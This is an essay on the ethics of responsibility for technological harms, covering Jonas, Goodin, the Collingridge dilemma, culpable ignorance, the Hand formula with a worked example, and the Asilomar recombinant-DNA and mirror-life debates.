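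The arguments differ most in the case of the hydrologist. She did not impose the risk, so on the risk argument she owes the villagers nothing. The role argument gives the same result unless monitoring water is part of her job. On Goodin's view, however, she has a responsibility to the villagers because they are vulnerable to her choice about whether to speak. *The Stranger Ethic* compares such cases to the Good Samaritan, who helps someone in need without having agreed to anything beforehand. Jonas's link between power and responsibility also supports a duty to speak, although his imperative is about much larger dangers.

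Goodin's result seems right here. Writing to the village takes the hydrologist very little effort, and if nobody else knows about the substance, the villagers may depend on her entirely. She owes them much less than the chemist does, since she can warn them but doesn't control the spray. If a hundred other scientists had published the same finding, her duty would be weaker still.

The investor's case depends largely on what "only profits" means. If he gave the company money to build its factory, he helped to impose the risk. If he bought a few shares from another shareholder, the company received nothing from him and the villagers would be in the same danger without him. A small shareholder also has little power to change anything, so neither Jonas's argument nor Goodin's requires much of him. Both would require more of a fund that could replace the board. As for the investor's role, the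 villagers have never heard of him and do not rely on him.

None of the four arguments supports the common feeling that someone who profits from a danger owes something to those it threatens, if that person neither contributed to the danger nor can do anything about it. Profit may be a good reason to make them help pay for the damage afterwards, but that responsibility is backward-looking and needs a separate argument.

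### Should the bad forecast count for more?

When forecasts about a technology conflict, Jonas thinks people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. He calls this the "heuristics of fear". The word "heuristic" is related to the Greek for discovering. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, takes Jonas to mean that fear can reveal what people value. For example, villagers may hardly think about their well until someone tells them the water could be poisoned.

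Jonas believes that people recognise evils more easily than goods and disagree about them less. The villagers may have very different ideas of a good life, but none of them wants kidney disease. He also observes that people fear for themselves without effort, while the fate of distant generations leaves them mostly unmoved. He concludes that they have a duty to imagine what might happen to those generations and to let it affect them.

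A duty to be afraid is odd, since people cannot simply decide to feel fear. Ferguson replies that they have some control over what they imagine. A driver who once nearly crashed at a junction can deliberately recall it when she approaches that junction again, and so drive more carefully.

The most important reason for favouring the bad forecast is that humanity itself may be at stake. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's rule that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or essence of humanity as a whole. Someone may reasonably risk her own savings for the chance of a fortune, but if humanity ceases to exist, nobody is left to recover from the loss.

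Critics can object that this way of thinking forbids too much, because people can imagine a disaster for almost any new technology, including many that turn out to be harmless. Refusing a technology can also end in disaster, for example if a country rejects a new vaccine and then suffers an epidemic. When every option has a bad forecast, fear alone is not enough to choose between them. Ferguson adds that fear can paralyse people who need to act.

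Jonas's defenders can point out that he called fear "an extremely useful first word" and denied that it was the last. He wanted people to start with the bad forecast and then think further. Ferguson finds some support for this in Aristotle, who claimed that fear inclines people to deliberate. Jonas's rule against gambling also covers only threats to humanity as a whole. The spray is not one, so he could allow the chemist to sell a version with a small risk.

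Other critics worry about the politics of Jonas's argument. He wondered whether people would accept the necessary limits only under a tyranny, perhaps with the help of what Plato called a noble lie. *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’* (Dinneen, 2014) defends him against the charge of authoritarianism, arguing that these passages are themselves meant to frighten readers into changing willingly, before circumstances force them to. The defence is clever, but it makes it harder to know when Jonas means what he writes.

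The defenders are right that Jonas's rule would not ban nearly everything. But the more they limit it to threats against all of humanity, the less it helps with ordinary products. For those, it mainly amounts to taking the bad forecast seriously before deciding. Dinneen notes that scholars generally credit Jonas with the theoretical basis of the precautionary principle, a more developed approach to acting under uncertainty, although Jonas never mentions it by name.

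### Does the duty ask too much?

A small company cannot track every drop of its spray for a century. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur worried that extending responsibility this far would make everyone responsible for everything, which could lead people to give up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that it is inappropriate to hold someone fully responsible if her responsibilities were unrealistic to begin with.

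The reply is that the duty depends on what a person can find out and do, as van de Poel and Sand's two conditions imply. The chemist has to run the tests a competent chemist could run, and keep checking after launch.

Expense alone does not remove the duty, however. Someone who cannot afford working brakes should leave the car at home, and a company that cannot afford basic safety tests should wait or start with a small trial. Companies can also share the expense. Goodin (1985) argues in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* that the welfare state is a particularly good way to meet some responsibilities to the vulnerable. By the same reasoning, companies could jointly fund a testing laboratory that none could afford alone.

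Innovators can also object that prevention deprives people of the technology's benefits. If a company delays a good drug for a year to run more tests, some patients may die waiting. Their deaths are harder to notice than deaths from side effects, but they matter just as much.

Jonas replies, according to the Claremont Review of Books, that people overrate progress because they assume the human condition must be improved whatever the consequences. This is reasonable when the benefit is a drier jacket, but much less convincing to a dying patient who needs the drug to survive.

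Goodin's argument works better for the patient's case. She is vulnerable to the company's decision to withhold the drug, just as other patients are vulnerable to its side effects, so the company has to consider both. A drug with serious risks may be worth having for someone who will die without treatment, especially if she understands and accepts those risks. The spray is different because customers get the benefit of staying dry, while the risks fall on villagers who drink the water and never agreed to them. The customers' convenience is a poor reason to endanger the villagers.

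Prevention often requires giving up less than this objection suggests, because developers rarely have to choose between a full launch and a ban. The chemist could at first sell the spray only in areas away from wells, or look for an ingredient that breaks down before it reaches the water. Where no such option exists and many people urgently need the technology, the objection is strong and can justify accepting some risk.

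### Doing more than anyone can demand

Even a reasonable duty leaves out much of what people admire in responsible innovators. Van de Poel and Sand distinguish holding someone responsible from taking responsibility. Others can hold the chemist responsible only if they have good grounds. But she can also take responsibility, as the woman worried about her neighbourhood's streets did, and do more than anyone could fairly require. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, which means they are good to do but not wrong to leave undone.

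Suppose the chemist has run every reasonable test and stopped selling the spray as soon as she learned about the wells. She might then spend years helping other companies avoid the same ingredient. The hydrologist might keep testing the wells in her free time, long after her warning has reached everyone who needs it. The investor might give his dividends to the village clinic. They would all deserve praise for doing these things, but it would be unfair to blame them for not doing them.

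This distinction makes the duty of prevention less demanding, since an innovator does not owe every good thing she could do. A company can also abuse the distinction by advertising its safety tests as a voluntary contribution to society when it owed people those tests all along. One way to tell whether a company owes something is to ask whether anyone could justly complain if the company didn't do it. The villagers could complain if the chemist had never checked where her spray went, but not if she had declined to spend years advising her competitors.

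## How can people answer for harms they can barely foresee?

The chemist could have tested where rain carries her spray, but with many new technologies, nobody knows what to test for. In 1908 it was still easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict that cars would pollute the air of whole cities. Today anyone can measure the pollution, but so much depends on cars that changing them is slow and difficult.

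David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, used this example to explain a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma, which he described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). According to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), the dilemma arises because people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about those effects and can still change the technology. Early on they lack the knowledge, and by the time they have it, change has become expensive. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as quoted in an essay in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

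Change becomes expensive partly because other technologies come to depend on the new one, so altering it means altering them too. By the time the harms are clear, many people also have an interest in keeping the technology as it is. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to come quickly and go to particular people, while its harms tend to come late and fall on everyone.

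The law review article argues from several decades of experience that the dilemma is less serious than it sounds, because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new factory process still burns fuel and leaves waste, and scientists already know much about the effects of fumes and waste. Likewise, the chemist cannot claim that nobody could have foreseen trouble from a long-lasting substance in drinking water, even if she was the first person to make it. Without such exceptions to the dilemma, developers would have almost no forward-looking responsibility for an emerging technology, because they would never know what to prevent while they could still prevent it cheaply.

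Airlines and nuclear power stations are harder cases, because rare combinations of small faults can cause a disaster. The article still counts both as successes, because relatively few organisations run them, engineers build in several layers of protection, and staff can learn from minor failures before a major one happens. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, had a dangerous design and untrained, reckless operators. About 35 people died soon after the accident, with about 4,000 later cancer deaths projected.

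Other risks have proved much harder to manage because the technology does harm in a way nobody has seen before, the danger depends on how society reacts, or the technology is a broad capability with no settled use. The article also warns that regulating late works only if the damage can be reversed. A country that puts millions of dirty cars on the road and cleans them up afterwards is relying on this.

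### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

A developer's options depend on what kind of knowledge she lacks. Decision theorists speak of risk when people know what might happen and how probable it is, as an insurer does with house fires. Under uncertainty, people know what might happen but have no reliable probabilities. The chemist would be uncertain if she knew that the spray could damage kidneys but not how likely that was. Under ignorance, people cannot list everything that might happen, which was the carmakers' position in 1908.

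Collingridge thought that people make decisions about new technologies under ignorance. He rejected the standard method of choosing the option with the highest expected gain, because nobody can calculate an expected gain without knowing the possible outcomes.

People can sometimes move from one of these conditions to another. In *Responsible Innovation*, Grunwald (2011) argues that a judgement about responsibility always depends on the quality of the available knowledge. He wants people to ask what they know about a technology's consequences and what they could know with more research. A toxicologist might end the chemist's ignorance by noticing that her spray resembles a substance that harms kidneys. A study of people who already drink from contaminated wells might then provide a probability. But no study helps with risks that stay hidden until the harm has happened.

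### Mistakes that people can correct

People who decide in ignorance will make mistakes, so Collingridge advised them to choose technologies that let them correct those mistakes. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and then correct it at little expense. He also wanted them to keep several options open. For example, a country that relies on two enormous power stations may have to keep running a bad one, while having many small stations would let it close a bad one without much trouble.

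Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the signs Collingridge used to spot technologies that are likely to be hard to correct. Such technologies take a long time to build, come in large units, need heavy investment and depend on specialised infrastructure. He applied these signs to cases including nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

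He also described how cautious planners can make their own forecasts come true. Energy planners may assume high demand, just in case, and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, which gives the planners every reason to think that building less would have been a mistake.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money and that developers cannot decide how much to buy without some idea of what might go wrong. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air for car fumes, because nobody knew there would be anything to monitor. If developers knew nothing, he argues, they might as well choose between options at random. A less flexible approach can also be reasonable when time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy prefers the weaker rule that at least some of the alternatives under development should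 be easy to correct.

Croy is right that developers need some forecast to decide what flexibility is worth. But Collingridge's warning signs are still useful, because an engineer can see many of them in the plans. If a dam will take fifteen years to build and a whole valley will come to depend on it, she knows mistakes will be hard to correct, even if she cannot predict them.

### When does ignorance excuse?

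Blame usually requires that the harm was foreseeable, but other kinds of knowledge may matter too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. It seems to matter whether John knew what the button did, whether he saw anything wrong with pressing it, whether he realised that Mary might fall, and whether he believed he could do something else.

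Philosophers usually judge responsibility for a consequence by whether the person could reasonably have foreseen it, even if she didn't. They disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. Some think a person is responsible for breaking someone's arm only if he had a broken arm in mind, while others think it enough that he expected someone to get hurt. The less specific requirement works better for new technologies, because the stricter one would let a developer escape blame for an unfamiliar disease even if she had good reason to expect her product to make people ill.

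John's ignorance is a poor excuse if he threw away the treadmill's manual without reading it. The philosopher Holly Smith calls throwing it away a benighting act, because it leaves him ignorant about what he does later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a pilot who begins take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds a parked aircraft's controls still, is on. She is to blame for the take-off if she is to blame for not knowing about the lock.

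The philosopher Gideon Rosen starts from this reasonable idea and reaches a surprising conclusion. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, sets out Rosen's argument in ten steps, which can be shortened as follows:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from an earlier failure for which she is to blame, such as not reading a manual.
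3. She is to blame for that earlier failure only if she knew at the time that she was failing in a duty to inform herself, or if she was to blame for not knowing it.
4. Therefore, all blame has to go back to a moment when someone knowingly acted against her own judgement of what she should do.
5. Nobody can be confident that such a moment occurred.
6. Therefore, nobody can be confident that anyone is to blame.

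Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement. Rosen thinks people can rarely tell it apart from a more ordinary weakness, in which someone talks herself into believing that the wrong act is acceptable. FitzPatrick mentions Eric Poehlman, a scientist at the University of Vermont who altered research data. Poehlman told a court that this had come to seem the right thing to do, because the people in his laboratory depended on grants for their salaries. If he was telling the truth, he did not knowingly do wrong when he altered the data.

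FitzPatrick first replies that akrasia is easier to recognise than Rosen believes. As he eats his third helping of ice cream in a week, he knows perfectly well that he shouldn't. People who feel guilty while doing something usually have good evidence that they disapprove of it.

FitzPatrick's more important reply is that people can be to blame for their ignorance without any akrasia. He imagines a ruthless businessman, named after Mr Potter in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sincerely thinks that his methods are acceptable. Potter is well educated and has met people who disagree with him, but he dismisses them as naive and keeps to people who share his views. FitzPatrick asks what others could reasonably have expected Potter to do about his ignorance. Potter would never rely on a single group of analysts with a vested interest when he buys shares. He therefore already knows how to test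 an opinion, and it is fair to expect him to test his moral opinions the same way. He fails to do so because he is arrogant and incurious, so his ignorance is culpable.

The philosopher Neil Levy answers that Potter has no reason, from his own point of view, to listen to people he considers foolish. Levy thinks we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could decide to do by reasoning from their existing beliefs. His objection is convincing for someone who has never learned that opinions need checking, and FitzPatrick would look further back in such a person's history before blaming him. It is less convincing for Potter, who checks opinions every day and need only apply that habit more widely. Many developers are like Potter. An engineer who demands three independent tests of a product's performance has no good excuse for accepting her own guess about its safety.

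FitzPatrick's test also excuses careful people. If a developer has looked where a competent person would look, and nobody in her field has reason to suspect a danger, others could not reasonably have expected her to know about it.

### A duty to find out

Rosen is sceptical about blame, so his argument mostly does not challenge forward-looking responsibility. It even relies on a forward-looking duty. He thinks people have "procedural epistemic obligations", or duties to take certain steps to inform themselves. John had one when he started working near machines he did not understand. Rosen doubts only that we can tell, after a failure, whether someone knowingly neglected such a duty.

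Philosophers who study forward-looking responsibility can therefore ask what someone ought to find out now, while there is still time to act on it. Answering this also makes later judgements about blame easier. Suppose a regulator tells the chemist in writing to test for her spray in groundwater, and she signs to confirm she understands why. If she then skips the test to save money, she can hardly claim that the duty never occurred to her. Even Rosen would have fewer doubts about blaming her than about blaming someone who had never heard of groundwater testing.

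Inquiry does not always settle whether an act is permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that people who are unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, even if their uncertainty is not their fault. He relies on a principle of restraint when an act might cause harm. People who still have serious doubts after an honest inquiry therefore have to take those doubts into account, and cannot treat them as permission to go ahead.

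### How much is it worth to know?

A duty to find out needs a limit, because developers could go on testing forever. One way to set it is a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose while nobody was aboard. Under this test, an owner is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Lawyers call this the Hand formula and write it as B < P × L.

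Suppose the chemist suspects, before she sells her spray, that it could reach the wells. Switching to another ingredient would remove the danger and cost 2 million. If she keeps the old ingredient and the harm occurs, it will cost 500 million. She should switch if the probability of harm is above the break-even point of 0.4%, which is 2 million divided by 500 million.

Unfortunately, one expert tells her that the probability is 0.1% and another says 2%, and she finds them equally credible. A perfect test would tell her which expert is right, though not whether the harm will actually happen. Her expected costs, in millions and before paying for any test, are:

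| Choice | If the probability is 0.1% | If the probability is 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old ingredient | 0.5 | 10 | 5.25 |
| Switch ingredients | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Test, then switch only if the probability is 2% | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Without more knowledge, she should switch, because switching has an expected cost of 2 million, compared with 5.25 million for keeping the old ingredient. The test would reduce the expected cost to 1.25 million, so it is worth paying up to 0.75 million for it. If it costs more than that, she should switch without testing. Under the formula, she must either test or switch, so being unable to afford the test is no reason to keep the old ingredient.

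An unreliable test may be worth nothing. Suppose the test points to the correct figure 80% of the time, whichever expert is right. If it pointed to the lower figure, the overall probability of harm would still be 0.48%, above the break-even point. The chemist would switch whatever the result, so she would have no reason to buy the test.

Testing matters more when the precaution is expensive. If switching cost 6 million, an uninformed chemist following the formula would keep the old ingredient and accept an expected loss of 5.25 million. A perfect test would lower her expected cost to 3.25 million, so it would be worth up to 2 million. In this case the test would also protect the villagers, because she would switch only if she learned that the danger was high.

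Most developers lack the information these calculations require. The chemist treated the two experts as equally credible, but under real uncertainty she may have no basis for that. She can still work out how far off that assumption would have to be to change her decision. If the precaution costs 2 million, switching remains the better choice as long as the more worried expert has at least about a 16% chance of being right. She can be fairly sure the chance is that high without knowing it exactly. But if nobody has thought of the danger, she has no figures to put into the formula.

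The formula also treats every loss as if money could make up for it, and it leaves out whether the loss can be undone. If the harm is irreversible, the chemist has a further reason to wait, because she can still sell the spray later.

Finally, the formula adds up losses without regard to who bears them. The chemist pays for the new ingredient, while the villagers suffer the disease. If switching cost 6 million, an uninformed chemist who followed the formula would save her own money by exposing the villagers to a danger they had never accepted. On the fairness argument that Ripstein's ideas support, she owes them more protection. The formula is a reasonable minimum for the care that developers owe other people, but developers sometimes owe more.

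### Who has to prove their case?

When nobody knows the probabilities, people often argue about who should have to prove what. Supporters of the precautionary principle think lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection. Governments agreed on a mild version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, under which lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stricter versions require developers to show that a technology is safe before they release it.

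The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in response. As a transhumanist, he wants people to use technology to overcome human limitations, and he thinks the freedom to innovate is extremely valuable. He wants those who propose a restriction to justify it with the available science rather than popular fears, count the benefits that people would lose, and keep the restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. He points out that hardly anyone understood the most important inventions when they first appeared.

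The two principles often recommend the same thing. Replacing a dangerous ingredient for 2 million meets both the Rio requirement that measures be cost-effective and More's requirement that they be proportionate. The principles differ most under uncertainty, because whoever has to prove something also has to pay for the evidence. If the villagers must prove that the spray is dangerous, the chemist has a reason not to test it, since her results could only help her opponents. Requiring her to prove that it is safe gives her a reason to test it, but no test can rule out every danger, so nobody could introduce a new medicine under such a rule.

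A compromise seems best. Developers should have to run the tests a competent person would run and publish the results. People who still want to ban the product should then have to explain why those results are not good enough. This respects More's concern for what people lose when governments restrict technology, without rewarding developers for staying ignorant.

### Treating society as a laboratory

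Laboratory tests cannot show what millions of people will do with a product. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that predicting social consequences cannot deal with the unknowns in technological change. He proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment and judging it by the principles doctors use for research on human subjects. Those who run the experiment should avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. According to *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, which applies his framework to jobs, people learn about a technology's risks only gradually after its introduction, and they can reduce uncertainty by learning deliberately and systematically.

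Any company that releases a product without knowing its effects is experimenting in a loose sense. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* explains that in a genuine experiment, somebody has to monitor the effects closely, since otherwise nobody learns anything, and it has to be possible to stop the experiment. A chemist who sells her spray everywhere and never tests well water is not running a genuine experiment, because she will not find out if she needs to stop.

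Stopping can be difficult even for people who want to. As *Editors' Overview* reports, the philosopher Kroes argues that the scientific notion of control loses its usual meaning for systems that include both people and technology. Nobody can hold conditions in a city steady while watching what a new product does to it, the way a chemist can hold the temperature of a flask steady. Some experiments also continue on their own, for example when a modified organism reproduces. This is one reason biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference wanted precautions in place beforehand.

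Consent is another problem. A patient can refuse to join a medical trial, but the villagers cannot refuse the chemist's experiment unless they have other water. Getting permission from every affected person would be impossible for most technologies, and requiring it would let a single objector stop a vaccine for everyone. A company can still respect people's autonomy to some extent by telling them what it is doing, giving them a say in when to stop, and starting where people can most easily opt out.

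### Can people learn to anticipate?

Responsible innovation is an approach to research policy that tries to build this kind of learning into a technology from the start. The European Union adopted it as a theme of Horizon 2020, its research funding programme. Its supporters usually describe it in four dimensions:

- Anticipation means exploring what a technology might do, including effects that nobody intends, without claiming to predict the future.
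- Reflexivity means examining one's own purposes and assumptions.
- Inclusion means listening to the public and to others with a stake in the technology.
- Responsiveness means changing course because of what one learns.

Anticipation addresses the early lack of knowledge in the Collingridge dilemma, and responsiveness addresses the difficulty of changing a technology later. But a company could hold workshops on all four and still do what it had planned. The chemist might invite the villagers to a meeting, write down their worries and then start selling the spray without acting on them.

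Genus and Stirling think much of the literature on responsible innovation neglects accountability and power. They argue that public consultations often remain marginal while others make the important decisions. They also report that Collingridge distrusted expert authority. In the 1930s, a scientist named Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings became the basis for a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. Listening to outsiders is therefore useful, because they may notice errors that a small group of experts has stopped looking for.

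Training might improve foresight. *Before Responsible Innovation* (Stone, van Grunsven and Marin, 2020) proposes a course in which engineering students spend several weeks tracing the history of one technology and one value. They then present the most hopeful and most fearful views of the technology and criticise the assumptions behind both. One of the cases is smart streetlights, which carry cameras and sensors. Authorities have used public lighting to police the streets for centuries, though many people regard the threat to privacy as new. Students who know this history should find it easier to foresee objections to the next kind of streetlight.

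This is a sensible idea, but the proposal includes no measurements of whether students foresee more after taking the course. In *Fostering responsible anticipation in engineering ethics education*, Van Grunsven, Stone and Marin (2023) develop the idea further and describe their answer as conceptual. To show that such training works, researchers would have to compare the predictions of trained and untrained engineers about technologies whose effects later became clear. That would take years, though researchers could start with technologies that change quickly.

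Institutions that specialise in foresight have a mixed record. The United States Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from the 1970s, when, according to Grunwald, the main task of technology assessment was early warning. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that such formal assessments have rarely guided decisions in advance, and that some have become mere procedure. This record is a good reason not to rely on forecasts alone, and makes Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes correctable more attractive.

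### Responsibility for what nobody controls yet

A developer may do everything a competent person would do and still be unable to control some dangers. Like the woman with unsafe streets, she may still take responsibility for them. Van de Poel and Sand argue that in such cases responsibility comes before control and gives her a reason to seek it.

Van de Poel and Sand think that taking on such a responsibility can sometimes become a duty. Whether it does depends partly on how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the person has or could acquire abilities that others lack, and how she is connected to the problem. She may be partly to blame for it, for example, or it may fall within her authority. They doubt that merely having helped to cause a problem is enough.

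The makers of a dangerous new technology often meet these conditions, because they usually understand it better than anyone else and decide when to release it. If the possible harm is grave, they can therefore have a duty to learn how to control it, even though nobody could reasonably expect them to control it today. This partly supports Jonas's view that gaining knowledge is a prime duty.

Van de Poel and Sand compare taking responsibility to making a promise. People should not promise what they cannot deliver, and even a promise they can keep may leave them too little time for their other obligations. No one else can make the promise for them. If a government gives a diplomat the task of ending the conflict in the Middle East, he becomes morally responsible for the task only when he accepts it, and he should not accept it if he has no chance of gaining the necessary influence.

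Trying to gain control can also create new dangers. Van de Poel and Sand use the example of geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate on a very large scale. It might help humanity take responsibility for climate change, but it might also introduce risks that nobody can control. People could try to control those risks too, but van de Poel and Sand worry that at some point the new risks will be clearly unacceptable. A developer who can reduce one danger only by creating another that she understands even less should probably not release the technology.

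## What happened when scientists acted on early warnings?

In the early 1970s a few biologists gave up experiments whose dangers they could not yet assess. They had learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours. His colleague Robert Pollack worried that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories use constantly and that lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put them into the bacterium, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he held off because he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe.

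By the summer of 1973, researchers had given *E. coli* a working antibiotic-resistance gene. The following July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance or toxin genes they did not already carry. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories feared that *E. coli* might spread the new genes through human, animal and plant populations. They had almost no data on the hazards, and wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also admitted that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

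Some of the signatories were doing this research themselves, which made the warning more credible. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium.

### From moratorium to rules

In February 1975, 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the work could resume. The organisers had limited attendance to encourage frank discussion. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues describe how participants debated a draft section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most experiments could go ahead under containment. Some participants used their free time to design bacteria that would be safer to work with.

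The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, issued rules in July 1976. The rules assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out (P4). They also set a level of biological containment. At the middle level, EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers also had to check that the bacteria were this weak by feeding them to animals.

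Legislators proposed several laws, but none passed. The NIH could still withhold money from anyone who ignored its rules, and it could amend them as researchers gained experience. Within a few years that experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the moratorium had slowed progress only briefly. Berg later thought this early caution had helped the technology succeed. In 1977, however, he told an interviewer that it had been right at the time but that he did not know whether he would do it again, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

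We should judge the decision by what he could have known in 1974, though his hesitation is understandable. Nobody could rule out serious harm, a pause would sacrifice little, and the rules were easy to relax. The rules met Collingridge's demand that people be able to correct their mistakes without great loss.

### What the biologists left out

The participants at Asilomar mostly asked how to do the experiments safely, and hardly asked whether to do them or who would benefit. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), said the meeting had dealt with "the means, not the ends". GMWatch campaigns against genetically modified crops, but the complaint was made long before its campaign began. In 1975 the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, quoted by Inf'OGM (2025), objected that nobody had explicitly considered the broader social and ethical implications, including the eventual engineering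 of human beings.

The omissions at Asilomar turned out to be important. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that participants did not discuss biological weapons because a recent treaty seemed to have dealt with them. The Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its Asilomar delegation were involved in it. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had also been horrified to discover that two universities had quietly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, people would have seen the scientists' self-regulation as a way to get rich.

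The scientists had another motive for restraint. Alex Capron, who attended the conference, recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the lawyers there warned the scientists that less sympathetic outsiders would step in if they didn't take the lead in being careful. This suggests that the threat of regulation can make voluntary restraint more likely.

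In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference there. The organisers invited social scientists, activists, Indigenous people and many young researchers. They also widened the agenda to include weapons, artificial intelligence and who should control biotechnology. Even so, a group of academics and civil society organisations challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy, as GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports.

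The participants had so many subjects to discuss that they could not agree on one set of rules. Instead, they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only about 10% of attendees. The 1975 meeting had reached a decision partly because it asked a narrow question. That narrow focus was defensible when the urgent issue was whether laboratory workers would fall ill, but a few invited experts had no special authority to decide what genetic engineering should be for.

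Containment has also become less useful as a general safeguard, because an airlock can't contain organisms that people release on purpose. John Marken, a researcher at Caltech, told Michigan Public that scientists now imagine microbes that live in concrete and repair its cracks.

### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. None exists, and evolution could not produce one because too many molecules would have to reverse at once.

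Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, cites a 1992 letter to *Science* which said that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, and that its makers should consider this before they started. Biologists remained interested in making it. Ornes, in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a February 2019 meeting where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and chose mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. That year the foundation awarded a grant to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, worth three million dollars according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Also in 2019, Ornes reports, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological threats, including mirror life.

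Some of the grant's recipients later changed their minds. In December 2024 they were among the 38 scientists who published a warning in *Science*. The argument of Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Immune systems rely on the handedness of molecules to recognise microbes, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium.
2. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs. If the immune system did not clear them, mirror bacteria could multiply and kill their host.
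3. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to eat them.
4. They could find food, because some nutrients have no handedness and bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on those alone.
5. Therefore, mirror bacteria might spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

Some evidence supports the first four steps. For example, experiments have found that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. But this evidence comes from separate molecules and ordinary bacteria, so the conclusion about a whole mirror organism is an extrapolation. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say most of them were sceptical at first.

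They ask for more than the biologists of 1975 did. They think no one should create mirror bacteria, even under strict containment, because laboratories have accidents and someone could fairly easily remove the safeguards from a weakened strain. They also want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but they recommend no new restrictions on mirror-molecule research that is not aimed at building an organism.

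### What followed the 2024 warning

*Danger in the mirror*, an article in The Biologist, reports that nobody is thought to be trying to create mirror bacteria now. Several American funders have said they will not pay for such work, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, according to the Spanish environmental news site ECOticias. The site also reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror cells. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct as a step towards government action. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

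Some scientists think the alarm about mirror bacteria is excessive. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would compete badly with ordinary bacteria and would not survive well. The biochemist David Perrin says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells, and he expects them to pose less risk than drug-resistant germs.

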